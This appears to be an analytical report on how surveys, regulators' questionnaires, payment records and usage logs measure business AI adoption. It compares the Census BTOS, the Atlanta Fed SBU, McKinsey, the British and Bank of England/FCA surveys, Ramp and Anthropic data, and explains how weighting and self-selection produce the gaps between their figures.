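|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each adoption rate by the share of firms gives an overall rate of 23 per cent, which agrees with the 23.3 per cent average of the national readings for the same six surveys. Weighting by the share of employment instead gives 34 per cent, about 11 points higher.

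Census Bureau researchers found a slightly larger difference. Their working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, put AI use at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. A simple calculation with four size groups should give a smaller difference, because it treats a firm of 300 workers and one of 300,000 alike. If the very largest firms use AI most, that gives them too little weight.

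The difference between 18 and 32 per cent accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's BTOS and the Atlanta Fed's SBU, leaving 46 unexplained. Even if every American firm with 250 or more workers used AI, and smaller firms used it at the rates in the BTOS, the employment-weighted rate would be about 68 per cent, ten points below the SBU's 78.

Firms of similar size gave very different answers in the SBU and the BTOS. The Atlanta Fed also published an SBU rate in which each responding firm counts once, and it was 69.4 per cent. Of those responses, 38.2 per cent came from firms with fewer than 50 workers and 27.4 per cent from firms with 250 or more. If these firms had reported AI use at the same rates as firms of their size in the Census Bureau's BTOS, the figure would have been about 30 per cent. That estimate understates the gap, because it uses BTOS rates from autumn 2026,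 when more firms had adopted AI than in November 2025.

Weighting appears to explain more of the gap when the calculation starts from the SBU, because the share assigned to each difference depends on the order in which the differences are removed. Firms with fewer than 100 workers supplied 53 per cent of the SBU's responses, so even if every larger firm used AI, about 42 per cent of these smaller firms would have to use it to produce the overall rate of 69.4 per cent. Smaller firms make up nearly 98 per cent of American firms. Allen notes that the two smallest size groups in the SBU report fairly similar rates of use. If those rates are equal, a firm-weighted SBU could not fall much below 44 per cent, and weighting could explain at most 34 of the 60 points.

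Between a quarter and just over half of the gap comes from counting workers instead of firms, and the rest comes from how the question was asked, who answered it and which firms took part. Allen is therefore right that the mix of firms accounts for "a considerable share" of the gap, but it probably does not account for most of it.

The employment-weighted figure from the BTOS also depends on a small number of responses from large firms. Only 2.2 per cent of the roughly 20,000 responses in a round, or about 440, come from firms with 250 or more workers, but these firms represent 56 per cent of employment. Chance alone gives their adoption rate a margin of error of four to five percentage points in any one round, which is one reason to average several rounds, as both Allen and Willison do.

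McKinsey's figure cannot be broken down in the same way, because there is no list of the world's organisations to compare its respondents with. But 36 per cent of them work for organisations with more than 1 billion dollars in annual revenue, while in the United States less than 1 per cent of firms have even 250 workers. The figure also counts people rather than organisations, and a respondent can say yes if a single department uses AI regularly. Only 44 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise.

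### Who fills in the form

The person who answers a survey for a firm may not know how its staff use AI. The SBU surveys senior executives, whom its economists consider best placed to comment on their firm's use of AI. The Census Bureau gets its answers from whoever fills in the form, perhaps a bookkeeper. The British interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology and, before continuing, checked that this person knew the firm's systems well.

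Many BTOS respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI, and the Bureau keeps them in the total. In the survey ending 4 October 2026, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses said yes, 63.0 per cent said no, and over 9 per cent gave neither answer. At the end of 2025, 10 to 11 per cent of firms nationally did not know. If those firms used AI as often as the rest, the true rate was about 20 per cent instead of 18. If all of them used it, the rate was between 28 and 29 per cent. Even that would leave most of the gap with the SBU unexplained, and Allen also doubts that this lack of knowledge is the main cause.

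Executives may instead overstate their firms' AI use. Allen suspects that they now feel pressure to report it, and draws on a larger study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. This gap suggests that executives see more potential in AI than their staff do, and perhaps that they want to see it.

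However, nine in ten of the same executives reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. An executive who overstated AI use to look modern would have had the same reason to exaggerate its benefits. The executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, so much of the 69 per cent may consist of honest answers about light use. In that case, the breadth of the SBU's question would explain more of its high figure than pressure to report AI use would.

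Workers' and firms' reports of AI use do not quite match. In the RPS, 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. In the SBU, 54 per cent of the workforce was at firms that used large language models. If all the workers who used generative AI were at those firms, about three-quarters of the staff there would have used it. But British firms that used AI told DSIT's interviewers in 2025 that an average of 30 per cent of their staff used it.

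Part of the mismatch comes from differences in country and date, and from DSIT's average counting small and large firms equally. Another part may come from "shadow AI", use that managers do not know about or have not approved, which DSIT acknowledges its interviews miss. Allen thinks shadow use is unlikely to still account for much of the difference, since so many executives now report using AI. That argument works for whether a firm uses AI at all, but less well for how many of its staff do, which is nearer to what a risk assessment needs.

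The RPS recruits through commercial online panels, which pay their members to answer questionnaires. It weights the answers to represent the population, but panel members are probably more comfortable with new software than colleagues of the same age and education. That would push the 41 per cent upwards by an amount nobody has measured.

Self-selection probably raises all of these figures somewhat. Under the odds formula for voluntary surveys, raising the 30 per cent expected from the SBU's mix of firms to 69 per cent would require firms that used AI to be about five times as likely as non-users to take part, over and above any such difference in the BTOS. In the Norwegian innovation experiment the ratio was about 1.5. The SBU covers business conditions in general and asked about AI only once in this period, so its executives had no special reason to join because of AI. Selection that strong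 is hard to believe, which again suggests that the list of technologies and the seniority of the respondents explain much of the gap.

Selection bias is a greater risk when people know a survey is about AI. McKinsey announces the subject of its questionnaire, and a manager with nothing to report has little reason to fill it in. Weighting by national output adjusts for too many answers from one country, but not for a lack of interest among people whose employers do not use AI.

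In 2026, the British government's telephone survey found that 32 per cent of firms used AI. The Office for National Statistics' regular business survey found about 35 per cent among firms with ten or more staff by June, up from 12 per cent earlier in its series. It found 28 per cent among firms with fewer than ten staff and 49 per cent among those with 250 or more. The two surveys are only roughly comparable, but their results are close, so the doubling of reported AI use in the telephone survey is unlikely to come only from a change in which firms answered.

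The British Chambers of Commerce, a business membership organisation, found that 54 per cent of firms used AI, up from 35 per cent the year before, according to *Major jump in tech adoption* from the Institute for Social and Economic Research (ISER) at the University of Essex. If the telephone survey and the ONS are right and the whole difference comes from who answered, firms that use AI were between 2.2 and 2.5 times as likely to take part in the Chambers' survey as firms that do not. The surveys may also have asked different questions. A ministry that relied on the Chambers' survey alone would have seen adoption rise by 19 percentage points in a year and might have concluded that more than half of British firms needed guidance.

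### What each survey leaves out, and what it is good for

A survey's adoption rate applies only to the kinds of organisation the survey was designed to cover, however many of them reply. The BTOS leaves out farms, public bodies and self-employed people who work alone, and Eurostat's survey covers only businesses with at least ten staff. About 57 per cent of US firms have fewer than five staff. In autumn 2026, according to the BTOS, 23.3 per cent of firms with one to four workers used AI, which was close to the national rate and higher than the rate among firms with five to 19. A threshold like Eurostat's would have excluded these smallest firms.

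The British telephone survey excludes firms with fewer than five employees and three sectors in which mistakes can do serious harm: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. A government using it to assess the risks of AI would learn about hotels, builders and advertising agencies, but almost nothing about hospitals, schools or benefit offices. This omission matters because AI use in health care can be above average. In American data, which cover private health care, more than a quarter of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI in the autumn of 2026, a higher share than among all businesses, though nursing homes and similar residential providers were only about half as likely to use it as doctors' surgeries and outpatient clinics.

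Each figure is useful for a different purpose. Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of American businesses that use AI, and it is the natural source for legislators who want to know how many firms a rule would affect. It is also run often enough to track change. Its broad question stayed the same from November 2025 until October 2026, and reported use rose by more than seven points over that time. Its estimates are probably too low, because a short general question misses some use.

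Allen prefers the RPS for measuring the share of workers who use generative AI. It suits questions about training, or about staff pasting confidential data into a chatbot, because it includes use that employers have not approved. The ONS report gives later figures from a comparison of countries, in which 43 per cent of American workers and around 36 per cent of British workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. Allen treats the SBU's 78 per cent as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work. An official who read it as the share of workers who use AI, or of firms that have adopted it, would overstate that share.

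Eurostat's survey is best for comparing European countries, since firms in each country get the same list of technologies. It is a poor guide to whether Europe is ahead of the United States. Worker surveys show higher use in the United States than in Europe, while the firm surveys seemed to show the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's economists attribute that reversal to the narrow question in the American firm survey.

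McKinsey's survey gives some information about managers at large organisations and how their use of AI is changing. In 2026, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars reported scaling up AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures are more informative than the headline figure of nearly nine in ten, which is already too high to show much further growth.

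The British telephone survey also has information about safeguards, which is rarer. In the 2025 wave, 84 per cent of firms using AI said people had at least some input into its outputs or checked them, and 67 per cent reported significant input or checking. Only 2 per cent reported none. The answers came from the person in charge of the technology, who may describe the firm's policy more accurately than its practice, and the firms least careful about oversight may also be the least willing to discuss it with a government interviewer. Even so, these figures come closer to measuring the chance of harm per use than anything in the other five surveys.

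None of these surveys measures exposure directly. The BTOS counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft a monthly newsletter the same as a firm that uses one to screen 100,000 job applicants. Weighting by employment doesn't solve this, because the people at risk from a screening system are mostly applicants, who are not in the firm's headcount.

A second general survey cannot easily fill the gaps either. The ONS series is the natural source for British sectors missing from the telephone survey, but ONS's (2026) answer to a freedom-of-information request indicates that the series leaves out finance and insurance. AI used in decisions about loans and insurance policies can affect large numbers of people, and the most detailed British evidence on firms in these sectors comes from the regulators that supervise them.

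## What can a regulator learn from a voluntary survey of the firms it supervises?

The Bank of England and the FCA cover the financial firms that the ONS leaves out of its business survey. They asked regulated firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and in the last three rounds the share of respondents using it rose from 58 to 75 to 86 per cent. These figures describe only the firms that answered, though members of Parliament and journalists have quoted such results as rates for the whole industry.

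### Who answered

In 2024 the Bank of England received 118 responses to its survey. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so fewer than one in a hundred took part. The Bank's report doesn't give the number of firms approached, so nobody can calculate the response rate. In 2026 the regulators used a web form that any firm could fill in, as Berchem described. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on AI agents.

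The regulators also asked firms to rate the materiality of each AI system, meaning the size of its impact. The table compares the Bank's 2024 results with the 2026 figures reported by DIGIT and in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms answering | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| Share of all regulated firms | Under 1% | Under 1% |
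| Respondents using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems rated high in materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |

Of the 118 respondents in 2024, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The other 31 were non-bank lenders, asset managers, brokers, payment companies, exchanges and others. Banks and insurers made up about three-quarters of the respondents, although most firms the FCA regulates are neither.

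The mix of sectors among respondents affects the headline rate. In 2024, 95 per cent of responding insurers and 94 per cent of international banks used AI, compared with 57 per cent in the group that includes exchanges and payment companies. Without the insurers and international banks, the overall rate would have been about two-thirds instead of 75 per cent. If twice as many insurers and international banks had answered, with the same rates of use, it would have been about 80 per cent. The rate could therefore rise five points between two rounds without any firm changing its use of AI.

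The regulators warned in 2026 that differences in respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparison with earlier years. Some of the increase is surely real, since the British government's telephone survey found that AI use also doubled in a year among firms outside finance, but we cannot tell from the published rates how much. Comparing only the firms that answered in both 2024 and 2026 would remove the effect of changes in respondents, but not the effect of changes in the questions.

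### What large respondents hide

The median respondent in 2024 reported nine uses of AI. Among the largest banks, whose failure could seriously disrupt the financial system, the median was 39 for UK banks and 49 for international ones. In 2026 almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems, and Wraight notes that the ten firms with the most accounted for 43 per cent of the total. On average, those ten had about seven times as many systems as the other respondents if only the 105 firms that finished the survey answered the question, and about 14 times as many if all 196 did.

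The same report gives some results as percentages of firms, which count a small building society the same as a global bank, and others as percentages of systems, which mainly describe a few very large companies. The finding that 39 per cent of systems come from outside suppliers is therefore weak evidence of how small firms get their software. An official who reads it alongside the finding that 86 per cent of firms use AI may assume that both describe the same typical firm.

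Suppose 400 small credit brokers buy the same tool to screen loan applicants, and each screens 500 people a year. Together they screen 200,000 people, as many as a large lender might. If four of the brokers answer the survey, the tool appears as four systems among thousands. Each broker might also rate its materiality as low, because the 2024 definition included the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's own solvency, both of which are small for a single broker. A fault in the tool could cause wrongful refusals at all 400 firms at once, but the survey would give the supervisor no sign that the tool was common.

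Some small firms may not know that they use AI, because it can be embedded in products they bought for another purpose. Respondents in 2024 expected the risk from these embedded or "hidden" models to be among the fastest to grow over the next three years. Large banks have staff who look for such models, but a broker with six employees probably relies on what its software vendor says.

### What the answers can establish

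A regulator can still learn a good deal from volunteers by asking questions that do not depend on a representative sample, the simplest being whether a practice exists at all. Eighty-six per cent of 196 firms is about 169, so at least that many regulated firms use AI. A single answer would also be enough to correct a supervisor who had assumed that no firm used agents for a particular purpose.

The survey gives stronger evidence of concentration among suppliers. In 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that respondents reported, compared with 73 per cent of the cloud providers they named in 2024. If many large banks depend on the same three companies, an outage at one of them could disrupt the financial system, whichever providers small brokers use. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle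 as critical third parties, so regulators oversee the services they provide to finance. However, the 79 per cent is a share of relationships, so a provider that runs a bank's payments counts the same as one that stores its old files.

A regulator can use firms' admissions of weakness to estimate the minimum size of a problem across the industry. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the firms completing the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, testing them for data leakage or reviewing them periodically. Only 24 per cent claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 per cent for the systems they build, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A firm has little reason to invent a weakness for its own regulator, and firms with poor controls have more reason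 than others to ignore the survey. The industry's shortfall in monitoring is therefore probably at least as large as reported, while the 94 per cent figure for policies is probably too high for the industry.

Supervisors can use survey answers to decide what to ask next. If four in five respondents rely on suppliers' assurances, an examiner visiting any bank could ask what the bank would do if an assurance turned out to be wrong.

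### Two findings from 2026

The most quoted result on agents is that only 2 per cent of respondents had deployed any with broad autonomy, meaning that they start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. The regulators put this question to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so 2 per cent is two firms. Eighty per cent used agents to support human decisions, 46 per cent had agents that act within set rules, and 22 per cent had agents that need human approval for certain actions.

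Even if the 105 had been a random sample, chance would leave a plausible range of about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Selection adds to the uncertainty. Under the odds formula for voluntary surveys, the true rate would be about 5.5 per cent if firms with broadly autonomous agents were only a third as likely as others to finish the questionnaire, and about 1 per cent if they were twice as likely, perhaps because they were proud of their systems.

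Most of the firms that did not answer are small, and many probably have no agents, so their answers would lower the percentage of firms with broadly autonomous agents. But they could only add to the number of such firms, which the survey puts at two or more. If one in 500 of 20,000 other firms had a broadly autonomous agent, the rate among them would be a tenth of the published figure, but the FCA would still have 40 such firms to find. For judging risk, the number of firms and what their agents are allowed to do matter more than the percentage.

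Some outside evidence supports the low figure at the largest firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the companies that do not let AI decide trades. The survey also found that no more than 9 per cent of respondents expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting deployments planned for the coming year.

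The Bank also published a 2 per cent figure for autonomy in 2024, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that autonomy was unchanged. The 2024 figure is the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, while the 2026 figure is the share of firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent. A firm with 50 AI systems, one of them fully autonomous, would have added one autonomous use out of 50 to the 2024 figure. In the 2026 figure it would count as one firm with an autonomous agent, provided the system was an agent.

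The second finding is that outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the systems that firms rate high in materiality. Small firms usually buy software because they cannot afford to build it, so the share would probably have been higher if more of them had answered. But a few large firms own so many of the systems that including one missing bank could lower the share. If respondents had reported 200 high-materiality systems, 106 of them from outside suppliers, adding 30 small firms with one bought-in high-materiality system each would raise the share from 53 to 59 per cent. Adding instead a single bank with 30 such systems, 25 of which it built itself, would lower it to 48 per cent.

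The rise from 35 per cent in 2024 is also partly uncertain, since the respondents changed. Still, Wraight reports that the number of high-materiality systems grew even though their share of all systems fell from 16 to 7 per cent. Together, these figures imply that respondents had at least 50 per cent more high-materiality systems from outside suppliers than in 2024, and that the total number of AI systems reported more than doubled. Generative AI, which few financial firms build from scratch, made up 56 per cent of systems in 2026. A rise is therefore credible for the firms that answered, although more firms answered in 2026, which must account for some of the growth in the number of systems.

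### How the figures reached policymakers

In November 2024 the Bank wrote that 75 per cent "of firms that responded to the survey" were using AI. That was 88 or 89 firms. By April 2025 Treasury Today (2025) was reporting the figure as "three quarters of UK firms", without saying that it covered only survey respondents in the financial sector.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, launched an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and published its conclusions in January 2026. It received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), so its evidence also came largely from people who chose to write. In *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (Jones, 2026), the adoption figure has become "more than 75% of UK financial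 services firms", with insurers and international banks in the lead. The same sectors led in the Bank's 2024 survey, which is almost certainly the source of the figure.

The committee accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. That recommendation would still be justified if the true adoption rate were 40 per cent, because it depends on how many important firms share a supplier. The inflated claim matters more for the committee's warning about harm to consumers. How many customers AI affects depends on which firms use it and for what. Banks and insurers gave most of the survey's answers, so it is a poor guide to AI use at the smaller lenders and brokers that many borrowers deal with.

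The Bank rejected the accusation. Its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, wrote to the committee on 1 April 2026 that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole. She called the survey "crucial ongoing insight" and expected risks to increase, perhaps rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The latest survey was then 16 months old, and the report on it contained no figures on AI agents.

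Besides the survey, the Bank had evidence from meetings with chief risk officers, a consortium it set up with industry, and round tables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Nearly all of these channels reach firms that are large or willing to take part, and the same firms tend to answer surveys. Agreement between the round tables and the survey is weaker confirmation than it appears, because a small payments company is likely to be missing from both. The main exception is the Bank's market intelligence work, in which officials meet market participants, including some that the Bank does not regulate.

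In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged that firms were still making only limited use of agentic AI in systemically important functions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported this alongside the survey's figures on autonomy. The survey is compatible with the FPC's view but adds little to it. Few firms run such functions, and their supervisors know them well and can ask each one directly. An average over 105 volunteers also does not show whether a particular clearing house or trading firm took part.

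The survey is also limited by its age, because firms answered in July and the FPC reported in late November. In the meantime, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI agents had continued to grow more sophisticated, and recent incidents had illustrated how hard they are to control, singly and in groups. Another 14 per cent of full-survey respondents had already said they planned to introduce agents within 12 months.

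### Compulsory questions and a global survey

State insurance commissioners in the United States have also surveyed insurers about AI, and several states used their legal powers to examine insurers to do so. An insurer cannot ignore such a request as easily as a British bank can ignore an open web form. In the Norwegian innovation experiment, a legal duty to answer more than doubled the response rate and lowered the reported share of innovating firms. If AI users in British finance were 1.5 times as likely as non-users to volunteer, as Norway's innovators were, correcting for this would lower the share of firms using AI from 75 to about 67 per cent in 2024, and from 86 to about 80 per cent in 2026.

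Those corrections are only illustrations, because an open form with a response rate below 1 per cent could have much stronger selection than an experiment in which two in five firms answered voluntarily. Examination powers bring in the reluctant firms but do not ensure full answers. A reluctant insurer may give the shortest answer the law allows, and a company with something to hide may have its lawyers write the reply.

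The FCA can also learn about AI through ordinary supervision. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gathers examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work, contact with industry and the regulator's AI Lab, where firms can test systems. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies, more than answered the 2026 survey. Selection affects this evidence too, because supervisors tend to look where they expect trouble. The share of examined firms with failings would therefore probably overstate the share in the industry, whereas the volunteers in a survey probably understate it.

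A survey can also be larger and more international without being more representative. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers firms and financial authorities in many countries. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), reports that more than 80 per cent of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 52 per cent were already experimenting with agentic AI. The full report's appendix displays the logos of some participating institutions, and this publicity may attract firms with AI projects to show. The British regulators' survey offers no such publicity because they publish only anonymous totals.

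The Cambridge adoption rate is close to the 86 per cent found in Britain, but the rates could be similar because AI users were keener to answer both surveys. The results on agents differ more. In the Cambridge survey, 52 per cent were experimenting with agents, while a few months later 80 per cent of the British respondents to the full survey had deployed them. The gap could come from differences in the countries covered, the timing, the definition of an agent or the firms that answered. The Cambridge survey's more useful result may be the gap between early experiments and use throughout an institution, because the headline rate counts both as adoption. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes that gap as significant.

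### Why regulators still ask for volunteers

The usual defence of a voluntary survey is that firms speak more freely when nobody forces them to answer. The results offer some support for this. In 2024, 46 per cent of firms that used or planned to use AI said they only partly understood the technology they had, and in 2026 three-quarters did not claim deep knowledge of the systems they buy. Firms afraid of their regulator would probably have claimed to know more.

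But most of the industry shares these weaknesses, and admitting them does a firm little harm. A lender that suspected its scoring model of discriminating against some applicants would be much less likely to say so on a form that goes to the FCA. Anonymous publication hides a firm's answers from its competitors and the press, but not necessarily from the regulators. The Bank's 2024 report thanks the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support throughout the process.

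A better argument for a voluntary survey is that it is fast. The regulators opened the 2026 survey in July, closed it on the 31st and published the results on 26 October. They could also add questions about AI agents without first justifying a new legal duty. A compulsory return would need a precise definition of an AI agent, so that firms knew what the law required of them, and by the time officials had agreed on one, firms might be using different technology.

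A voluntary survey is also less of a burden on firms, especially small ones. A bank with 49 AI systems may need several departments to describe them all, while a two-person mortgage broker would have to stop work to read definitions that mostly do not apply to it. Of the firms that chose to take part in 2026, 91 did not complete the full questionnaire. The regulators therefore have the least information about agents from firms that found the form too long, lost interest or could not answer the questions. A supervisor would especially want to hear from a firm that cannot say what its agents are allowed to do.

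## What do spending records, usage logs and public registers show that surveys miss?

Spending records, usage logs and public registers can reveal AI use at firms that would never answer a survey. A firm that abandons a questionnaire about AI still pays for its software, and the supplier still logs how the firm's staff use it. These sources are also subject to selection bias, because spending records include only customers of the company that publishes the data, and public registers include only systems that somebody decides belong there.

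### Payments

The best-known spending record comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Ramp counts a firm as an AI adopter in any month when the firm pays any amount for an AI product or service, and identifies those payments from merchant names and receipt line items. By this measure, 46.6 per cent of firms on the platform used AI in December 2025, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), gives 56.8 per cent for October 2026.

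Payment records show how much a firm spends on AI, which a yes-or-no survey question cannot. In September 2026 the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, according to Ramp, while the top 1 per cent spent a median of $9,567.53. The adoption rate counts both kinds of firm equally. Payments can also show which departments are buying. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June, and Kharazian suggests that they may be buying chatbots. This early sign is useful to officials worried about harm to the public, because support chatbots, unlike coding assistants, talk to customers.

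Spending is a poor measure of AI use when prices are falling. AI suppliers charge many business customers by the token, a unit of text a few letters long. Among firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking these charges, spending on tokens rose by 8.9 per cent in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while the number of tokens rose by 37.1 per cent. Recent spending figures also change as late transactions arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised its July estimate for the heaviest spenders from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000.

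Spending records miss some AI use. Ramp's data do not capture staff use of free chatbots or personal accounts, and they probably undercount firms that get Google's Gemini as part of their Workspace office software. A recruitment package that ranks applicants with AI may appear on the bill only as recruitment software.

### Ramp's dispute with the Census Bureau

Ramp argued for nearly a year that the Census Bureau's survey, the BTOS, greatly understated AI use. Ramp was right about the old question, which the Bureau broadened in November 2025. In the Bureau's own test interviews, some respondents answered no to it and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

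Even with the new wording, Ramp's figure was almost 29 points above the official 18 per cent in December 2025, and the gap has not closed since. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the official rate between 17 and 20 per cent from December to May, while Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) has 50.4 per cent of businesses paying for AI in March. Ramp often points out that it misses free tools and personal accounts, but those omissions make its figure too low, so they cannot explain why it is so much higher than the government's.

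JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) also uses payment records. It searched the 2019–2025 transactions of 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts for payments to more than 500 AI tools.

| Source | Firms covered | What counts as AI use | Result, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Customers of its card and bill-payment service | Any payment for AI that month | 46.6% |
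| JPMorganChase | Small businesses with Chase accounts, including those without employees | Any payment for AI since 2019 | 17.7%; 26.1% of those with employees |
| BTOS | Businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks, paid or free | About 18% |

JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7 per cent is close to the Census figure, but this is partly coincidence. The Chase figure includes one-person businesses, which the BTOS excludes and which buy AI less often. It also counts a firm that paid once in 2021 and then stopped, and leaves out free tools.

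The comparison between Ramp and Chase is more informative. Both use payment data, so confusing survey questions and untrue answers can't explain the difference between them. Chase's method should give the higher rate, because it keeps counting firms that have stopped paying. Yet Chase's rate for employers is about 20 percentage points lower than Ramp's, which suggests that the two companies have very different customers.

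Ramp publishes its results by firm size and sector so that researchers can reweight them, but reweighting would close only part of the gap with the BTOS. In September 2026, 50.0 per cent of Ramp's small customers paid for AI, so an index made up entirely of small firms would be only about six points below the published 55.9 per cent. Even accommodation and food, which had the lowest rate of the seven sectors in Ramp's table, was at 33.0 per cent, above the 24.6 per cent that the BTOS found across the whole economy at about the same time.

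The remaining difference is between Ramp's customers and other firms of the same size and industry. If the Census figure for December 2025 were correct and both sources measured the same thing, the odds formula for voluntary surveys would imply that firms using AI were about four times as likely as other firms to be Ramp customers. A ratio that high is more plausible for Ramp than for the Atlanta Fed's survey, because a firm that moves its accounts to a young financial technology company is probably quick to buy other new software too.

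When Ramp (2025) introduced the index, it called it "a fair criticism" that its customers are more likely than others to adopt AI. In a later account of its data, Ramp described them as faster-growing and more "tech-forward" than the average American business, and recommended the index as a guide to where other firms are heading. That use may be reasonable, but it assumes that slower firms will follow the same path.

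Ramp also sells services to the firms it counts, including the tool for managing spending on tokens. A firm with a large AI bill has more reason to buy that tool than a firm with none, so some firms may be in the sample because they use AI. Ramp also benefits when businesses believe that their competitors are spending heavily on AI and that they need help controlling the cost. In mid-2026 Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* said the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", when the company's own index was little more than half. At October's pace of one point a month, the index would take more than three years to reach 100%.

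The sample has also grown, from over 30,000 firms in spring 2025 to over 85,000, so new customers could account for part of the upward trend, though they are unlikely to account for most of it. If 50,000 existing customers had stayed at the September 2025 rate of 43.8 per cent and 35,000 firms had then joined, about 73 per cent of the newcomers would have to pay for AI to lift the index to 55.9 per cent. That is nearly the share in Ramp's information sector, which includes software companies.

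Figures for Ramp's customers soon get reported as figures for American businesses in general. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added Ramp's series to its public economic database in 2026, with "Ramp Businesses" in their titles. But the bank's introduction to them, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), opens by saying that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. Readers who stop there will get a figure more than twice the Census Bureau's.

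Governments could collect spending data themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) urged the Census Bureau to ask firms how much they spend on AI in its main yearly survey of business finances. The Bureau was then planning to remove the survey's existing detail on software. A question about AI spending would cover firms whatever bank or card they use, though accountants would still have to decide how much of a software bill counts as AI.

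### Usage logs

Suppliers of AI systems hold the most detailed record of use, because every message creates an entry. The supplier normally draws a sample and has an AI model sort the conversations into categories, so that no employee has to read them. Anthropic (2026) describes hourly use of its Claude models in the June edition of its Economic Index. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under half at weekends, when people turned more to medical questions, emotional support and investment advice. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A survey of firms would miss these patterns, which a safety team could use to decide when a faulty answer about tax would do the most damage.

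Logs also record what people did rather than what they say they do. Most British firms using AI told the government's interviewers that people had a hand in its outputs, but Anthropic's logs are less reassuring about Claude Code, which can work through long tasks alone. When people used it to produce a blog post or article, the median session contained one human instruction. In the ordinary chat product or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Claude Code users may still have edited the article afterwards, outside the log.

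The people behind the entries are harder to identify. Anthropic matches each conversation to the occupation that typically performs the task, but acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents to its own survey, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude to write, analyse and program. An official who used the logs to count users by occupation would therefore find few managers.

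Anthropic's survey has its own selection problem. The company invited a random sample of users, dropped respondents with fewer than five recent sessions, and linked the remaining 9,700 or so to their usage logs. About 30 per cent of them worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women. Because Anthropic has logs for everyone it invited, it could compare the usage of people who answered with that of people who did not, which few organisations that run surveys can do.

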